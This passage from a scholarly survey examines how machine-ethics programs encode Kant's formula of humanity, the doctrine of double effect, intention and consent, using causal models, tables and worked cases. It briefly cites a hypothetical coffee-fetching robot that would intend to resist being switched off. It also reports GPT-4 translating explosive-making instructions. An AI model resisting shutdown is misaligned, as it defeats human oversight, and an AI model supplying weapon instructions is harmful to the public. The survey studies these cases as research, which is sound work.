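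An event now involves someone only if it is bad for him. Berreby and colleagues call this a first approximation and allow finer definitions in particular domains. An action now also counts as one of its own consequences, which makes it easier to add up everything it does. The aims of giving a treatment are now all events that end someone's illness, including the transplants.

The rule now permits the treatment that cures 99 people and leaves one unchanged. It still forbids Alpha, Beta and Gamma, all of which kill, but so does a simple ban on causing death. Berreby and colleagues note this agreement and suggest that the two principles would differ in cases of theft or lying. They are right, at least if the modeller attaches the harm to the act itself. In Lindner and Bentzen's model of the false promise, borrowing the money is bad for Alice. The 2017 version of the rule didn't count this harm,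 because an act wasn't one of its own consequences. In the journal version it is, so the rule forbids the loan.

However, the change to "involves" has an odd result. Only harmful events can now make an action impermissible, so the aim clause can excuse only harmful events. Ann may still kill Carl if his death is her aim. A modeller could add a clause forbidding harms that are aims, but then every harm would make an action impermissible, whether or not the agent aimed at it. This is the do-no-harm principle that Lindner and Möllney used to demonstrate their explanations, and it has nothing specifically to do with ends.

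The transplants show how the excuse works when an event is good for one person and bad for another. In a second run, Berreby and colleagues add respect for the dead as a value, which every transplant violates. The Kantian verdict does not change, because each transplant also cures someone, so it is an aim and the rule excuses it. Gamma is impermissible because of its killings, but the rule excuses taking the livers, the act that comes closest to using the dead merely as a means.

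In the same way, the rule could permit the surgeon in the familiar case to kill one unwilling person for his organs. Suppose the modeller represents the operation as a single event that kills the donor and cures the recipient, and defines the aims as in the journal version. The event ends an illness, so it is an aim, and the rule permits the operation. If the modeller represents it as a killing followed by a cure, the rule forbids it. This is another form of the problem of closeness. On the footbridge, merging the collision with the death made the man count as used under Reading 1, but here merging the killing with the cure makes the operation permissible.

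The table below uses Lindner and Bentzen's own cases for a direct comparison. Each consequence in their models becomes an automatic event. Each entry in their affect relation becomes an involvement under the 2017 rule, but only the negative entries do under the journal version. The revenge killing is the case in which Carl's death is the goal.

| Case | 2017 rule | Journal version | Lindner and Bentzen, Reading 1 |
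|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers for Alice to please Celia | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Amputation to survive | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| False promise | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Killing in revenge | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Turning the trolley onto one person | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

The journal version forbids the false promise, but it also forbids the amputation, because losing the leg is bad for Bob and isn't his aim. The 2017 rule permits the amputation only because the model assigns the harm to the action itself. If the modeller made losing the leg a separate event, the 2017 rule would forbid the amputation too.

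The same difficulty arises in ordinary medicine. Suppose a drug cures every patient after a day of nausea. Nobody aims at the nausea, so both versions forbid the drug. Lindner and Bentzen's rule permits it because the cure is a goal that is good for the same patient. A rule that examines effects one at a time can't let a benefit to a person make up for a harm to them, so it forbids much of what doctors do.

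Berreby and colleagues leave the Kantian rule out of their trolley example because they include only the principles that explicitly handle the prevention of harm. In that example, an agent can save five people by diverting the trolley towards two others or by pushing one person off a bridge. An aim in this program has to be an event that happens, so preventing the crash that would kill the five can't be an aim. The rule would forbid both options if it were applied, because each causes a fatal crash that isn't an aim.

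### Omissions and better causes

The group's later work has mostly concerned the parts of the framework that the ethical rules depend on, such as causation. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) add omissions, which occur when an agent could perform an action and doesn't. An omission doesn't change the state of the world, but it counts as a cause of whatever the action would have changed. They also distinguish causing an event from enabling someone else's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John only enables Pat's action.

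If the Kantian rule covered omissions, it would forbid Bob's failure to rescue Alice, because that failure would cause her to drown, which isn't his aim. Lindner and Bentzen need a second principle to reach that result. But if Bob stayed on the beach because he wanted Alice dead, the rule would permit it, because her drowning would be his aim. And if the rescue would ruin his suit, an indifferent Bob would have no permissible option, because he doesn't aim at ruining his suit either.

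Bourgne and others later developed a framework called ACE, for action, causality and ethics. According to its abstract, *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) allows for several agents and simultaneous events, and formalizes each ethical principle together with the extra information about a case that the principle needs. Sarmiento and colleagues, who build on ACE, restate the Kantian rule as forbidding any action with consequences that involve an individual and aren't among the action's ends. This doesn't repair the rule, because "involve" again covers both good and bad consequences, and it still doesn't exclude harmful ends.

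The rule that every effect on a person must be an aim has been attributed to the 2017 program, to Lindner and Bentzen, and to ACE. Lindner and Bentzen's rule doesn't require an agent to aim at every effect on a person she uses, so the attribution to them is inaccurate.

Sarmiento and colleagues' own contribution is a better account of causation, but combining it with the Kantian rule gives an uncomfortable result. If their two factories start polluting the lake together, the rule forbids both, since neither aims at depriving the village of water. If the speaker factory starts first, the rule permits the medicine factory to start, although it discharges the same waste. A better account of causation gives the program a more accurate list of consequences, but the rule still requires the agent to aim at every consequence that involves a person.

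Bourgne's (2023) conference talk on ACE, *Éthique et causalité*, presents code for the doctrine of double effect. For the formula of humanity, the slide has only Kant's words and a remark that one must specify which individuals the events affect. Lindner and Bentzen's affect relation contains the same information, and Olson's complaint that such entries are subjective would apply here too. Naming the individuals would at least let the program compare what an action does to a person with what the agent wants for that person. The 2017 rule can't make this comparison because it uses a count of people.

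## Intended means, side effects and the doctrine of double effect

Researchers in machine ethics usually turn to the doctrine of double effect when they want a program to distinguish a harm that someone uses as a means from a harm she merely causes. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, and it applies to actions that have both good and bad effects. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) summarises it as requiring that the agent intend the good effects, that she not intend the bad ones as an end or as a means, and that the good outweigh the bad side effects. Traditional statements add that the action itself must not be wrong.

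### Formal versions

Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, put the doctrine into a causal model in which an agent's intentions are a set of consequences, and anything else her action causes is a side effect. Bentzen applied this to a dilemma from the roboticist Alan Winfield's experiments, in which a robot has to keep others out of danger and sometimes can't save them all. For most civilian robots, he preferred a rule that improves things for most of the people involved and makes nobody worse off, and he reserved double effect for disasters and war.

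The version in HERA, by Lindner and colleagues, grew out of this work. It permits an action if:

1. the action itself is good or neutral;
2. the agent intends no bad consequence;
3. she intends at least one good consequence;
4. no bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one;
5. the consequences taken together are good.

Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) later extended HERA's approach from single actions to whole plans, using several ethical principles.

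In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote similar conditions in a logic with operators for what an agent believes, intends and ought to do, so that a theorem prover can check them. In their version, the agent's other obligations must not forbid the action, and the good must exceed the bad by a margin the modeller sets. They also proposed adding the conditions to an existing AI system as a checking layer, which works only if the system exposes a few facts about its own model.

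Berreby and colleagues (2015) took a third approach, testing a logic program on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect. Their program traces the chain of events from the action to see whether the harm led to the good. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner doubt that this can capture the causal issues, because the program can't express what would have happened otherwise. This objection is weak for the ban on harmful means, because tracing the chain of events handles cases like the safety barrier, where the but-for test fails. It is stronger against attempts to work out what an agent intends.

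### Where the doctrine and the formula part

The formula of humanity concerns how people are treated, so it can prohibit an act that harms nobody. For example, it prohibits Bob from giving Alice flowers only to please Celia, which the doctrine of double effect permits because that doctrine concerns harm.

The disagreement also runs the other way. Doctors once treated advanced syphilis by infecting patients with malaria, because the fever helped against the disease:

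```
fever := infect
cured := fever
Effects:  fever (patient, −),  cured (patient, +)
Goal:     cured
```

The fever is bad and causes the cure, so HERA's version of the doctrine forbids the treatment. Lindner and Bentzen's rule permits it, as it permits amputation, because the doctor's goal is good for the patient she uses as a means. Catholic ethics covers such cases separately with the principle of totality, which lets a person sacrifice part of the body for the good of the whole. HERA's double-effect models can't express that principle because they don't represent the people an action affects.

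The two principles also differ over side effects. Suppose a trolley is heading for person 6, and pulling the lever would turn it onto persons 1 to 5:

```
survive6 := pull
survive1 := ¬pull        (likewise survive2 to survive5)
Goal of pull:  survive6
```

The five deaths don't help to save person 6, so under Reading 1 the agent doesn't use the five people and may kill them to save one. Under Lindner and Bentzen's meritorious principle, she should even do so, because pulling has a goal that benefits somebody and refraining has no goals. Reading 2 forbids pulling, but it also forbids turning a trolley away from five people onto one. The doctrine of double effect gets both cases right because it requires weighing the good effects against the bad.

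| Case | Double effect (HERA) | Lindner and Bentzen, Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers for Alice to please Celia | permitted | forbidden |
| Curing a patient by giving him a fever | forbidden | permitted |
| Turning the trolley from five people onto one | permitted | permitted |
| Turning the trolley from one person onto five | forbidden | permitted |
| Pushing a man off the footbridge, with the collision recorded as the harm | forbidden | forbidden |

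HERA also has a principle against instrumental harm. The slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Part II* list this principle as consequentialist and the formula of humanity under "patient-focused deontology". These labels fit the table fairly well, because a ban on instrumental harm concerns a kind of bad consequence, regardless of who suffers it.

### Deriving intentions from choices

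The formula of humanity and the doctrine of double effect both depend on what the agent aims at, and in every program so far the modeller enters that aim by hand. Several researchers have tried to derive it instead, using the idea that someone intends an outcome if she would lose her reason to act once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the agent's beliefs, in the form of probabilities for the causal models she considers possible, and from a utility function that scores how much she values each complete outcome. EU below is her expected utility, the average score weighted by those probabilities. REF(a) is a reference set, the alternatives with which the modeller compares the action a. Slightly simplified, the definition is:

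```
By doing a, the agent intends to affect X if X belongs to a set S of outcomes such that
  (1)  EU(a)  ≤  EU(b, with S fixed at the values it has under a)   for some b in REF(a)
  (2)  no smaller set drawn from S satisfies (1)
```

Condition (1) holds if some alternative would be at least as good for her once the outcomes in S were settled. Condition (2) removes incidental outcomes from S.

An example from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, shows how this works. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. To include an instrumental step, I have added a variable for the garage and some numbers:

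```
garageBurnt  := fire
insurance    := garageBurnt
carDestroyed := fire
Worth to Bob:  insurance +10,  garageBurnt −4,  carDestroyed −2,  fire −1
```

Setting the fire is worth 10 − 4 − 2 − 1 = 3 to Bob, and not setting it is worth 0. To find out what he intends, we guarantee one outcome at a time and see whether not setting the fire becomes worth at least 3:

| Guaranteed outcome | Worth of not setting the fire | Does Bob intend it? |
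|---|---|---|
| insurance | 10 | yes |
| garageBurnt | 10 − 4 = 6 | yes |
| carDestroyed | −2 | no |

If the garage burned down by itself, Bob would get the money without doing anything. So he intends to burn it, although he would rather keep it. Losing Alice's car doesn't benefit him. Adding the car to a set that already contains the garage or the money doesn't make its loss intended, because condition (2) allows only the smallest sets. The definition therefore distinguishes, without a list of goals, a means Bob dislikes from a side effect he dislikes.

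Ward and colleagues want instrumental steps to count as intended. In another of their examples, a robot that is supposed to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. They build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and correct a fault in it. Suppose a recommendation algorithm is designed to keep a user watching, and its best result is that he falls asleep with the app running, though it can't cause this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends him to "watch" only when he is asleep. Ward and colleagues add to the definition the circumstances in which the agent is relying on an outcome, and they prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what she believes her decision causes.

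### Would this expose a padded goal?

Holding the claimed outcome fixed would immediately expose the crudest false claims about intention. If the man who pushes someone off the footbridge claims to be acting for world peace, fixing world peace changes nothing, because the push doesn't affect it. Ward and colleagues prove a condition that makes such cases quick to check. An agent can intend an outcome only if the causal graph has a path from her decision to the outcome and from there to something she values.

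Real side effects are harder to count as intended. Suppose Ann shoots Carl for an inheritance worth 10 to her, at a risk she values at −2, and a lenient modeller adds that she also wanted to spare him a painful old age. If sparing him is worth 1 to her, shooting is worth 9. If she already had the money, not shooting would be worth 10, so the money alone explains the killing, and sparing Carl isn't part of what she intends. If sparing him is worth 3, shooting is worth 11, so the money alone no longer explains the killing, and both outcomes count as intended. But then Ann would shoot Carl for his own good even if she already had the money. The modeller has to defend that claim, or else claim that the money by itself wouldn't have been worth the risk. Either claim is much more specific than an extra entry in a list of her goals.

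The definition treats a considerate taxi passenger the same way as Ann. He wants to get across town and sincerely hopes that the driver makes a living. Being at his destination is worth 10 to him, the fare costs him 3, and the driver's income is worth 1, so the ride is worth 8. If he were already there, staying put would be worth 10, so by this definition he doesn't intend the driver's income. If he uses the driver, Lindner and Bentzen's rule therefore forbids the ride. To pass, he would have to be willing to pay for rides he doesn't need. His concern for the driver limits how he travels but doesn't give him a reason to travel. That is close to what Kant meant by an end that limits the pursuit of other ends, and a definition built from reasons to act leaves it out.

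The flowers example shows the opposite error. Suppose Bob cares only about Celia's happiness, which is worth 10 to him, and the flowers cost him 1. If Alice were happy anyway, Celia would be too, and Bob could save his money. So by this definition he intends Alice's happiness as a step towards Celia's. If a program added his derived intentions to the goal list, he would have a goal that is good for Alice, and the rule would permit the gift, which Lindner and Bentzen invented as an example of what it forbids. The rule would also wrongly forbid the malaria treatment, because the fever is an intended step and would become a goal that is bad for the patient.

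The end test needs only what the agent wants for its own sake, whereas the definitions pick out everything she is counting on. They are therefore much better suited to the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intending harm even as a means. In the flowers example, a modeller could use the same machinery differently, by holding Celia's happiness fixed and checking whether Bob still gives Alice the flowers. He does if Alice's happiness is worth 5 to him, and doesn't if it is worth nothing. This answers the question about Celia being away, which can't be answered with Lindner and Bentzen's own models. But the result also depends on the price of the flowers, so a Bob who likes Alice a little fails the test if they are expensive.

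Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves found a related gap. In their example, a student studies for an exam because she values both good grades and the job they will get her. Holding the good grades fixed also secures the job, so the grades alone explain her studying, and under the definition she doesn't intend to get the job. Adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment separates the grades as a means from the grades as an end, so the job counts as intended again, but a modeller has to notice the problem first.

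### What the definitions need to know

The definitions replace a list of goals with several things that are also hard to observe. One is the agent's beliefs, which are needed to handle cases like the following. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when, out of nervousness, he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't intend this killing, because he doesn't know who the pedestrian is.

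Formal definitions of intention also need a set of alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent who can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin his own new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. Compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to protect his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the option that society regards as the moral one. This is sensible, but the intention attributed to the agent then depends partly on the modeller's view of what is moral. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) has a weaker requirement. An agent directly intends a result only if, among other conditions, she could foresee that some available alternative was less likely to cause it.

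The biggest problem is that the modeller chooses the utilities. He sets how much Ann cares about Carl's old age, and he could set it higher. Ward and colleagues avoid this with a behavioural version of their definition, which depends on whether the agent changes what she does when an outcome is guaranteed in her surroundings. The two versions agree if the agent does the best thing for herself in every changed situation and switches only for a strict gain. Ann's secret reasons could then be tested, at least in principle, by giving her the money and seeing whether she still shoots.

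One way to test whether an agent intends an outcome is to tell it that the outcome is already guaranteed and see whether it acts differently. This is more practical with software than with people. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 only advised him to call an ambulance. When he added that one was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended an ambulance to come. But the test can give the wrong answer, because telling an agent that an outcome is guaranteed also gives it other information. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.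 A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence drew GPT-4's attention to what the text was.

*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent be rational. In its example, smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. To find out which one a smoker smokes for, a researcher changes each separately. If the smoker stops when smoking no longer gives pleasure, but carries on when it no longer leaves tar, pleasure was the aim. The model links what the agent does to what would have happened had she not intervened. However, the paper assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure, and its basic definition covers only one action with one target. For agents with imperfect knowledge, it refers to *Intents in Actions* (Halpern and Friedenberg, 2025), which takes account of what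 the agent knows.

Their proof covers effects that follow separately from the action, as pleasure and tar do. The flower, fever and footbridge cases are causal chains, where changing the intermediate step also changes the end. To find out whether the agent cares about the step itself, the researcher has to change the step while holding the end fixed.

None of this removes the problem of closeness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that on the looped track, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, and intends his death if a single variable covers both. Their definition also conflicts with Kleingeld's judgment about Manuela, who turns the trolley without meaning to use the man. She would have had no need to turn it if it were going to hit him anyway, so she counts as intending the collision, just as Tili does.

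One might try to close the gap by counting foreseen harms as intended. Lawyers call this oblique intent when the harm is a near-certain side effect of what someone directly intends. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds it to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. This may suit criminal law, but it would undermine the doctrine of double effect. In the ordinary lever case, the one person's death is nearly certain, so the agent would intend it, and the doctrine would forbid pulling the lever. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) instead offers a logic in which someone can intend one thing without intending a logically equivalent thing. This keeps side effects out of an agent's intentions, but it also makes it easier for the man on the footbridge to claim that he intended only to stop the trolley.

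### What people and language models judge

Ordinary moral judgement seems to track the distinction between means and side effects. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible on the looped track, where the man's body stops the trolley, than on the ordinary one. But people also weigh outcomes. In experiments by Kleiman-Weiner and others, participants were more accepting of pulling the lever when more people were on the main track, or when the only person on it was the agent's brother.

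Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tried to go beyond trolley problems in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They had GPT-4 fill in causal templates to produce 50 scenarios, each in eight versions. The versions varied in whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable or would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to stop someone else. In one scenario, an architect renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of it.

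They tested 10 of the scenarios. In a preliminary experiment, 80 people rated how good or bad the outcomes were, and the harms in the means and side-effect versions were rated about equally bad. Then 100 people judged how permissible each action was and whether the agent intended the harm. This second experiment used only mild harms, because severe ones can hide the effects of other factors.

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
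|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable harm | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |

Fränken and colleagues found that people judged harm as a means only slightly more harshly than harm as a side effect, and that it mattered much more whether the harm was avoidable. The researchers had also expected harmful actions to seem worse than omissions, but the results didn't support this.

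GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 shifted their ratings in the same direction as people did when harm was a means or was avoidable. The models' ratings correlated with human ones, though less closely for intention than for permissibility. On the intention question, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. Both models date from 2023, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so these results are little evidence of how a current model would judge.

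The weak effect in people may come partly from the scenarios. Fränken and colleagues report that GPT-4 struggled to tell means from side effects when it wrote both versions at once, so they generated the versions separately and checked that stage by hand. Closing the park is still a doubtful example of harm as a means. Noor needs the residents out of the way, much as the usher needs the spectator gone, and she gains nothing from their disappointment. Someone who doesn't think Noor is really using the residents has little reason to judge the two versions differently.

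The experiment also tests only the part of the formula of humanity that overlaps with double effect, because somebody is harmed in every item. Testing what is distinctive in Lindner and Bentzen's rule would require stories about people like Alice, who benefit from being used by someone who doesn't care about them. The same templates could produce such stories if the harm were replaced with a benefit, and researchers could then see how many people agree that Bob's gift of flowers is immoral.

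## Consent and other agents' plans

If Bob tells Alice that he is giving her flowers only to please Celia, and Alice likes the idea and plays along, few people would object to the gift. Lindner and Bentzen's rule still forbids it because the equations, effects and goals haven't changed. Kant objects to the false promise because the lender can't agree to what the borrower is doing, but neither Lindner and Bentzen's definitions nor Berreby and colleagues' rule includes any condition about agreement.

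### A willing donor and a deceived lender

Dora agrees to give a kidney to Ravi, a stranger who will die without one. Her surgeon thinks only about saving Ravi:

```
raviLives := operate
Effects:  operate (Dora, −),  raviLives (Ravi, +)
Goal:     raviLives
```

The operation is bad for Dora and brings about the surgeon's goal, so he uses her under both readings. His goal does her no good, so the rule forbids the transplant. It would also forbid him to drug her and take the kidney. He could satisfy the rule by also aiming at something good for Dora, such as her joy at Ravi's recovery, but such an aim would also excuse taking a kidney by force from someone he expected to be glad about it later.

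The opposite mistake occurs when someone deceives a person for her own good. Alice is about to gamble away her rent money. Bob borrows it, promising to return it on Friday, and gives it to her landlord instead:

```
rentPaid := borrow
Effects:  borrow (Alice, −),  rentPaid (Alice, +)
Goal:     rentPaid
```

Bob uses Alice, but his only goal is good for her, so the rule permits the false promise.

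If a modeller added a background fact called consents, true for Dora and false for Alice, neither verdict would change. In Lindner and Bentzen's definitions, only actions and consequences can affect a patient, and the tests for means and ends do not use background facts.

Putting consent into an equation makes the rule's verdicts worse. Suppose the hospital won't release a kidney that a surgeon took without consent, so that raviLives := operate ∧ consents. If Dora agrees, the surgeon achieves his goal through her, and the rule forbids the operation as before. If she refuses and he operates anyway, Ravi dies and the surgeon achieves no goal. Under Reading 1 he has therefore used nobody, and the rule permits the operation.

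### What kind of consent

Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, offers a definition precise enough to try to encode. An agent uses another person merely as a means if and only if:

1. she uses that person as a means to her ends, and
2. she does not, "as a matter of moral principle", make this use conditional on the person's consent.

Consent here means "genuine actual consent" to serving the agent's end in that particular way. Consent isn't genuine if it rests on deceit, manipulation or misunderstanding. The person must be competent and must know what the end is, how the agent plans to use her and what this will require of her. Alice agreed only to lend money until Friday, so she didn't consent to Bob paying her landlord with it. Bob's kindness doesn't justify this, since on Kleingeld's account Kant's formula rules out tricking even an egoist into supporting a good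 cause.

The second condition concerns the agent's reasoning, not just what the other person thinks. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who subjects prisoners to dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner, a utilitarian, sincerely consents because he thinks the benefit to others outweighs his own agony. The dictator laughs at this and would have used him anyway. A test based only on consent would clear the dictator in this prisoner's case alone, which seems wrong, because she treats all the prisoners the same way and for the same reason.

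The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on treating persons as means surveys the main alternatives. Each has a standard counterexample:

| Someone uses a person merely as a means if | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| the person hasn't actually consented | Too strict: a physician tries an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient because nothing else could save him |
| the person can't prevent the use by refusing | Too strict: a passer-by resuscitates a collapsed jogger |
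| the person can't, as a matter of logic, share the agent's end | Too lenient: a mugger's victim might happen to want him to have 100 dollars |
| the agent's behaviour prevents the person from choosing whether to contribute to the end | Too strict: lost hikers secretly follow a man who knows the way down |
| the person couldn't pursue the agent's end without irrationally thwarting an end she won't give up | Too strict: two players compete fairly for a title that only one can win |

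Each account would require different information from a modeller. A causal model could represent the ability to refuse by setting the person's refusal to true and checking whether the use still happens. To represent shared ends, the modeller would need a list of every patient's goals, whereas Lindner and Bentzen list goals only for the agent's actions. The modeller would also have to mark the agent's nearest goal, because the patient might share the more distant ones.

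One could instead ask what the person could rationally consent to. The philosopher Derek Parfit argues that the man on the footbridge has sufficient reason to agree to his own death, because it would save five people. On that account, the pusher might not be using him merely as a means, even if the man objects. A program would also need information about how strong everyone's reasons are, which the affect relation doesn't include.

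Another proposal drops consent and counts using a person as mere use when it breaches a duty to that person. This would make the formula easy to apply for anyone who already had a complete list of duties, but most modellers want to use the formula to produce such a list.

### An illustration: making use conditional on consent

The extension below is an illustration of how a modeller might add Kleingeld's condition to a Kantian causal agency model. It is not part of HERA. Each patient p other than the agent gets a background fact, agrees_p, which is true if p genuinely agrees to the use in question. The model also gets a policy D, which gives the action the agent would choose under any setting of the background facts. If w is the situation in which she acts, the new rule is:

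```
Permitted(a):  for every patient p other than the agent,
               if Means(p) then D(w with agrees_p set to false) ≠ a
```

The rule requires that the agent would have acted differently if the person had not agreed. It needs no separate check that the person did agree. If agrees_p is already false, setting it to false changes nothing, so the policy still selects the action the agent performs and the requirement is not met.

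Dora's surgeon now acts permissibly if he would have cancelled the operation had she refused, whereas before he acted impermissibly. If he would have operated regardless, the rule forbids the operation even though she agreed, which is the result Kleingeld wants for the dictator. Under Reading 1 he also uses Ravi, since an achieved goal counts as a cause of itself, so he must make the operation conditional on Ravi's agreement too. Alice did not agree to what Bob did with her money, and he took it anyway, so the rule now forbids his false promise, which was previously permitted.

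| Case | Lindner and Bentzen, Reading 1 | With the consent condition, Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dora agrees, and the surgeon would have stopped if she had refused | forbidden | permitted |
| Dora agrees, but the surgeon would have operated anyway | forbidden | forbidden |
| Bob deceives Alice to pay her rent | permitted | forbidden |
| Alice knows about the flowers and plays along, and Bob would have dropped the idea otherwise | forbidden | permitted |
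| A passer-by resuscitates an unconscious jogger | permitted | forbidden |

The verdict in the flowers case assumes that Celia is willing to be pleased, because Reading 1 counts her as used too. Adding extra goals no longer helps an agent justify an action, because benefiting a person no longer excuses using them.

The jogger is a serious problem. Kleingeld avoids it by arguing that the passer-by uses the resuscitation, not the jogger, as the means of saving her life. But the program determines who is used from causes and effects. Resuscitation affects the jogger and brings about the goal, so under Reading 1 she counts as used, and she can't consent while unconscious. The five people on the trolley track count as used for the same reason. This caused no problem under the original rule, but the new rule forbids anyone to rescue them without asking them first.

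Formosa would excuse using someone without consent when that person isn't competent to give it. Taken alone, this exception would also excuse someone who assaults a victim whom another person has drugged. A better repair might keep Lindner and Bentzen's end test for people who can't answer and require consent from everyone who can. This would permit the passer-by's act, because he aims at the jogger's survival, but not the assailant's, because he aims at nothing good for his victim.

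Even this repair forbids one rescue that should be permitted. Kleingeld describes a man who roams the parks looking for unconscious joggers to resuscitate, purely to become famous. He uses the jogger merely as a means. Kleingeld replies that his reasoning is impermissible but his outward action isn't, and compares him to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the fair price out of self-interest. The reply is convincing, but a program that followed it would have to judge the agent's reasoning and the action separately. The causal encodings return a single verdict, and a robot deciding whether to start resuscitation mostly needs a verdict on the action.

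The new entries also require judgements that the old model didn't. The modeller must decide whether Dora's agreement is genuine, since she might be Ravi's employee or might not have understood the risks. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent must always be explicit and whether agreeing to a general policy covers each application of it. The modeller must also decide what the surgeon would have done if Dora had refused, which the record of a successful operation won't show. This is easier with software, because a tester can rerun the program with the consent entry switched off.

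The policy leaves out the agent's reason for it. Kleingeld's dictator might decide, for her own amusement, to experiment only on prisoners who consent. The illustrative rule would permit her experiments because she would stop whenever someone refused. Kleingeld condemns her because her restraint is a whim and not a moral principle, but D records only what she would do.

Sometimes even genuine consent seems insufficient. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rich man offers to pay for good schools for a poor woman's children if she becomes his personal slave, and she agrees. Kleingeld holds that people may not consent to slavery, and that others may not ask them to. An encoder would need a list of uses that consent cannot justify, which amounts to entering some of the moral answers by hand.

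The rule exempts the agent because consent fits badly with duties to oneself. Bob, for example, presumably consents to his own suicide. Kleingeld sets duties to oneself aside, noting that Kant thought people who use themselves merely as means are in conflict with themselves and that their own consciences repudiate what they do. This inner conflict is hard to express as a background fact.

### Plans that conflict

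The published encoding that comes closest to requiring consent is the principle of autonomy that Hooker and Kim (2018) proposed in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. It forbids an agent to adopt a plan that interferes with other people's plans, and it doesn't use causal models. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) restated the principle for AI systems in general in *Taking Principles Seriously*. It is one of three principles, and the other two are a requirement to maximize utility and a generalization principle that descends from the formula of universal law. They trace the autonomy principle to the formula of humanity but say that their formulation differs from Kant's.

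The basic unit is an action plan, written C(a) ⇒ A(a), which means that agent a takes the reasons C to justify doing A. This is close to a maxim, though Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, avoids Kant's word because it brings in ideas that aren't relevant. Agent a's plan is consistent with agent b's plan C′(b) ⇒ A′(b) when:

```
◇a P(A(a) ∧ A′(b))   ∨   ¬□a P(C(a) ∧ C′(b))
```

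Here ∨ means "or", P(S) means that S is physically possible, □a S means that rationality requires a to believe S, and ◇a S means that a can rationally believe S. So two plans are consistent if a can rationally believe that both actions could happen, or that the reasons for them could never both hold. An agent violates someone's autonomy by adopting a plan inconsistent with hers, provided that her plan is ethical and she hasn't given informed consent.

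Kim and colleagues illustrate the test with a woman who wants to cross the street to a bus stop. (They don't give her a sex.) A bystander sees a car that she hasn't noticed and pulls her back:

```
Her plan:  wantsBus ∧ stopAcrossStreet ∧ ¬carComing  ⇒  cross
His plan:  carComing ∧ sheIsAboutToCross             ⇒  pullBack
```

A pedestrian can't cross the road while a man is pulling her back, so their actions conflict. But her reasons for crossing include that no car is coming, and his reasons for pulling her back include that one is. Their reasons can't both hold, so he doesn't violate her autonomy. If he pulls her back when the road is clear, their reasons can both hold, and he does violate it. The test gives more weight to her plan, including its conditions, than to what she was physically doing. This is an attractive feature that the causal encodings lack.

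The formula forbids less than it seems to when outcomes are uncertain. In another example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind, so braking might cause a collision. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake, because she can rationally believe that no collision will follow, even if that is improbable, but she can't believe that the pedestrian's plans will survive if she drives on. By this reasoning, a man who fires a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger doesn't violate her autonomy, since he can rationally believe that the empty chamber might come up, so the utility principle would have to forbid the act.

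When the outcomes of both options are certain, the principle can forbid both. In the trolley case, pulling the lever conflicts with the plans of the person on the side track, and not pulling it conflicts with the plans of the other five, just as not braking conflicts with the pedestrian's plans. The agent therefore violates somebody's autonomy whatever she does. Applying the principle to inaction gives a better result in the beach case, where Bob's failure to rescue Alice conflicts with all her plans for that week. Lindner and Bentzen needed a separate principle to condemn him.

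A person who throws a bomb into a crowd may not know whose plans he will ruin. Hooker and Kim therefore apply the principle to several people's plans taken together. A plan is forbidden if the agent is rationally bound to believe that it interferes with those plans jointly, when they are compatible with one another. Hooker and Kim don't define interference further, and assume it is clear enough for practical purposes.

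### How consent enters a plan

Hooker and Kim work through consent with a medical example. A machine reminds a patient to take his medicine, and he refuses. If the machine tells a supervisor, he will lose some privileges. Its policy is to report him only if he consented to such reports when he entered the institution:

```
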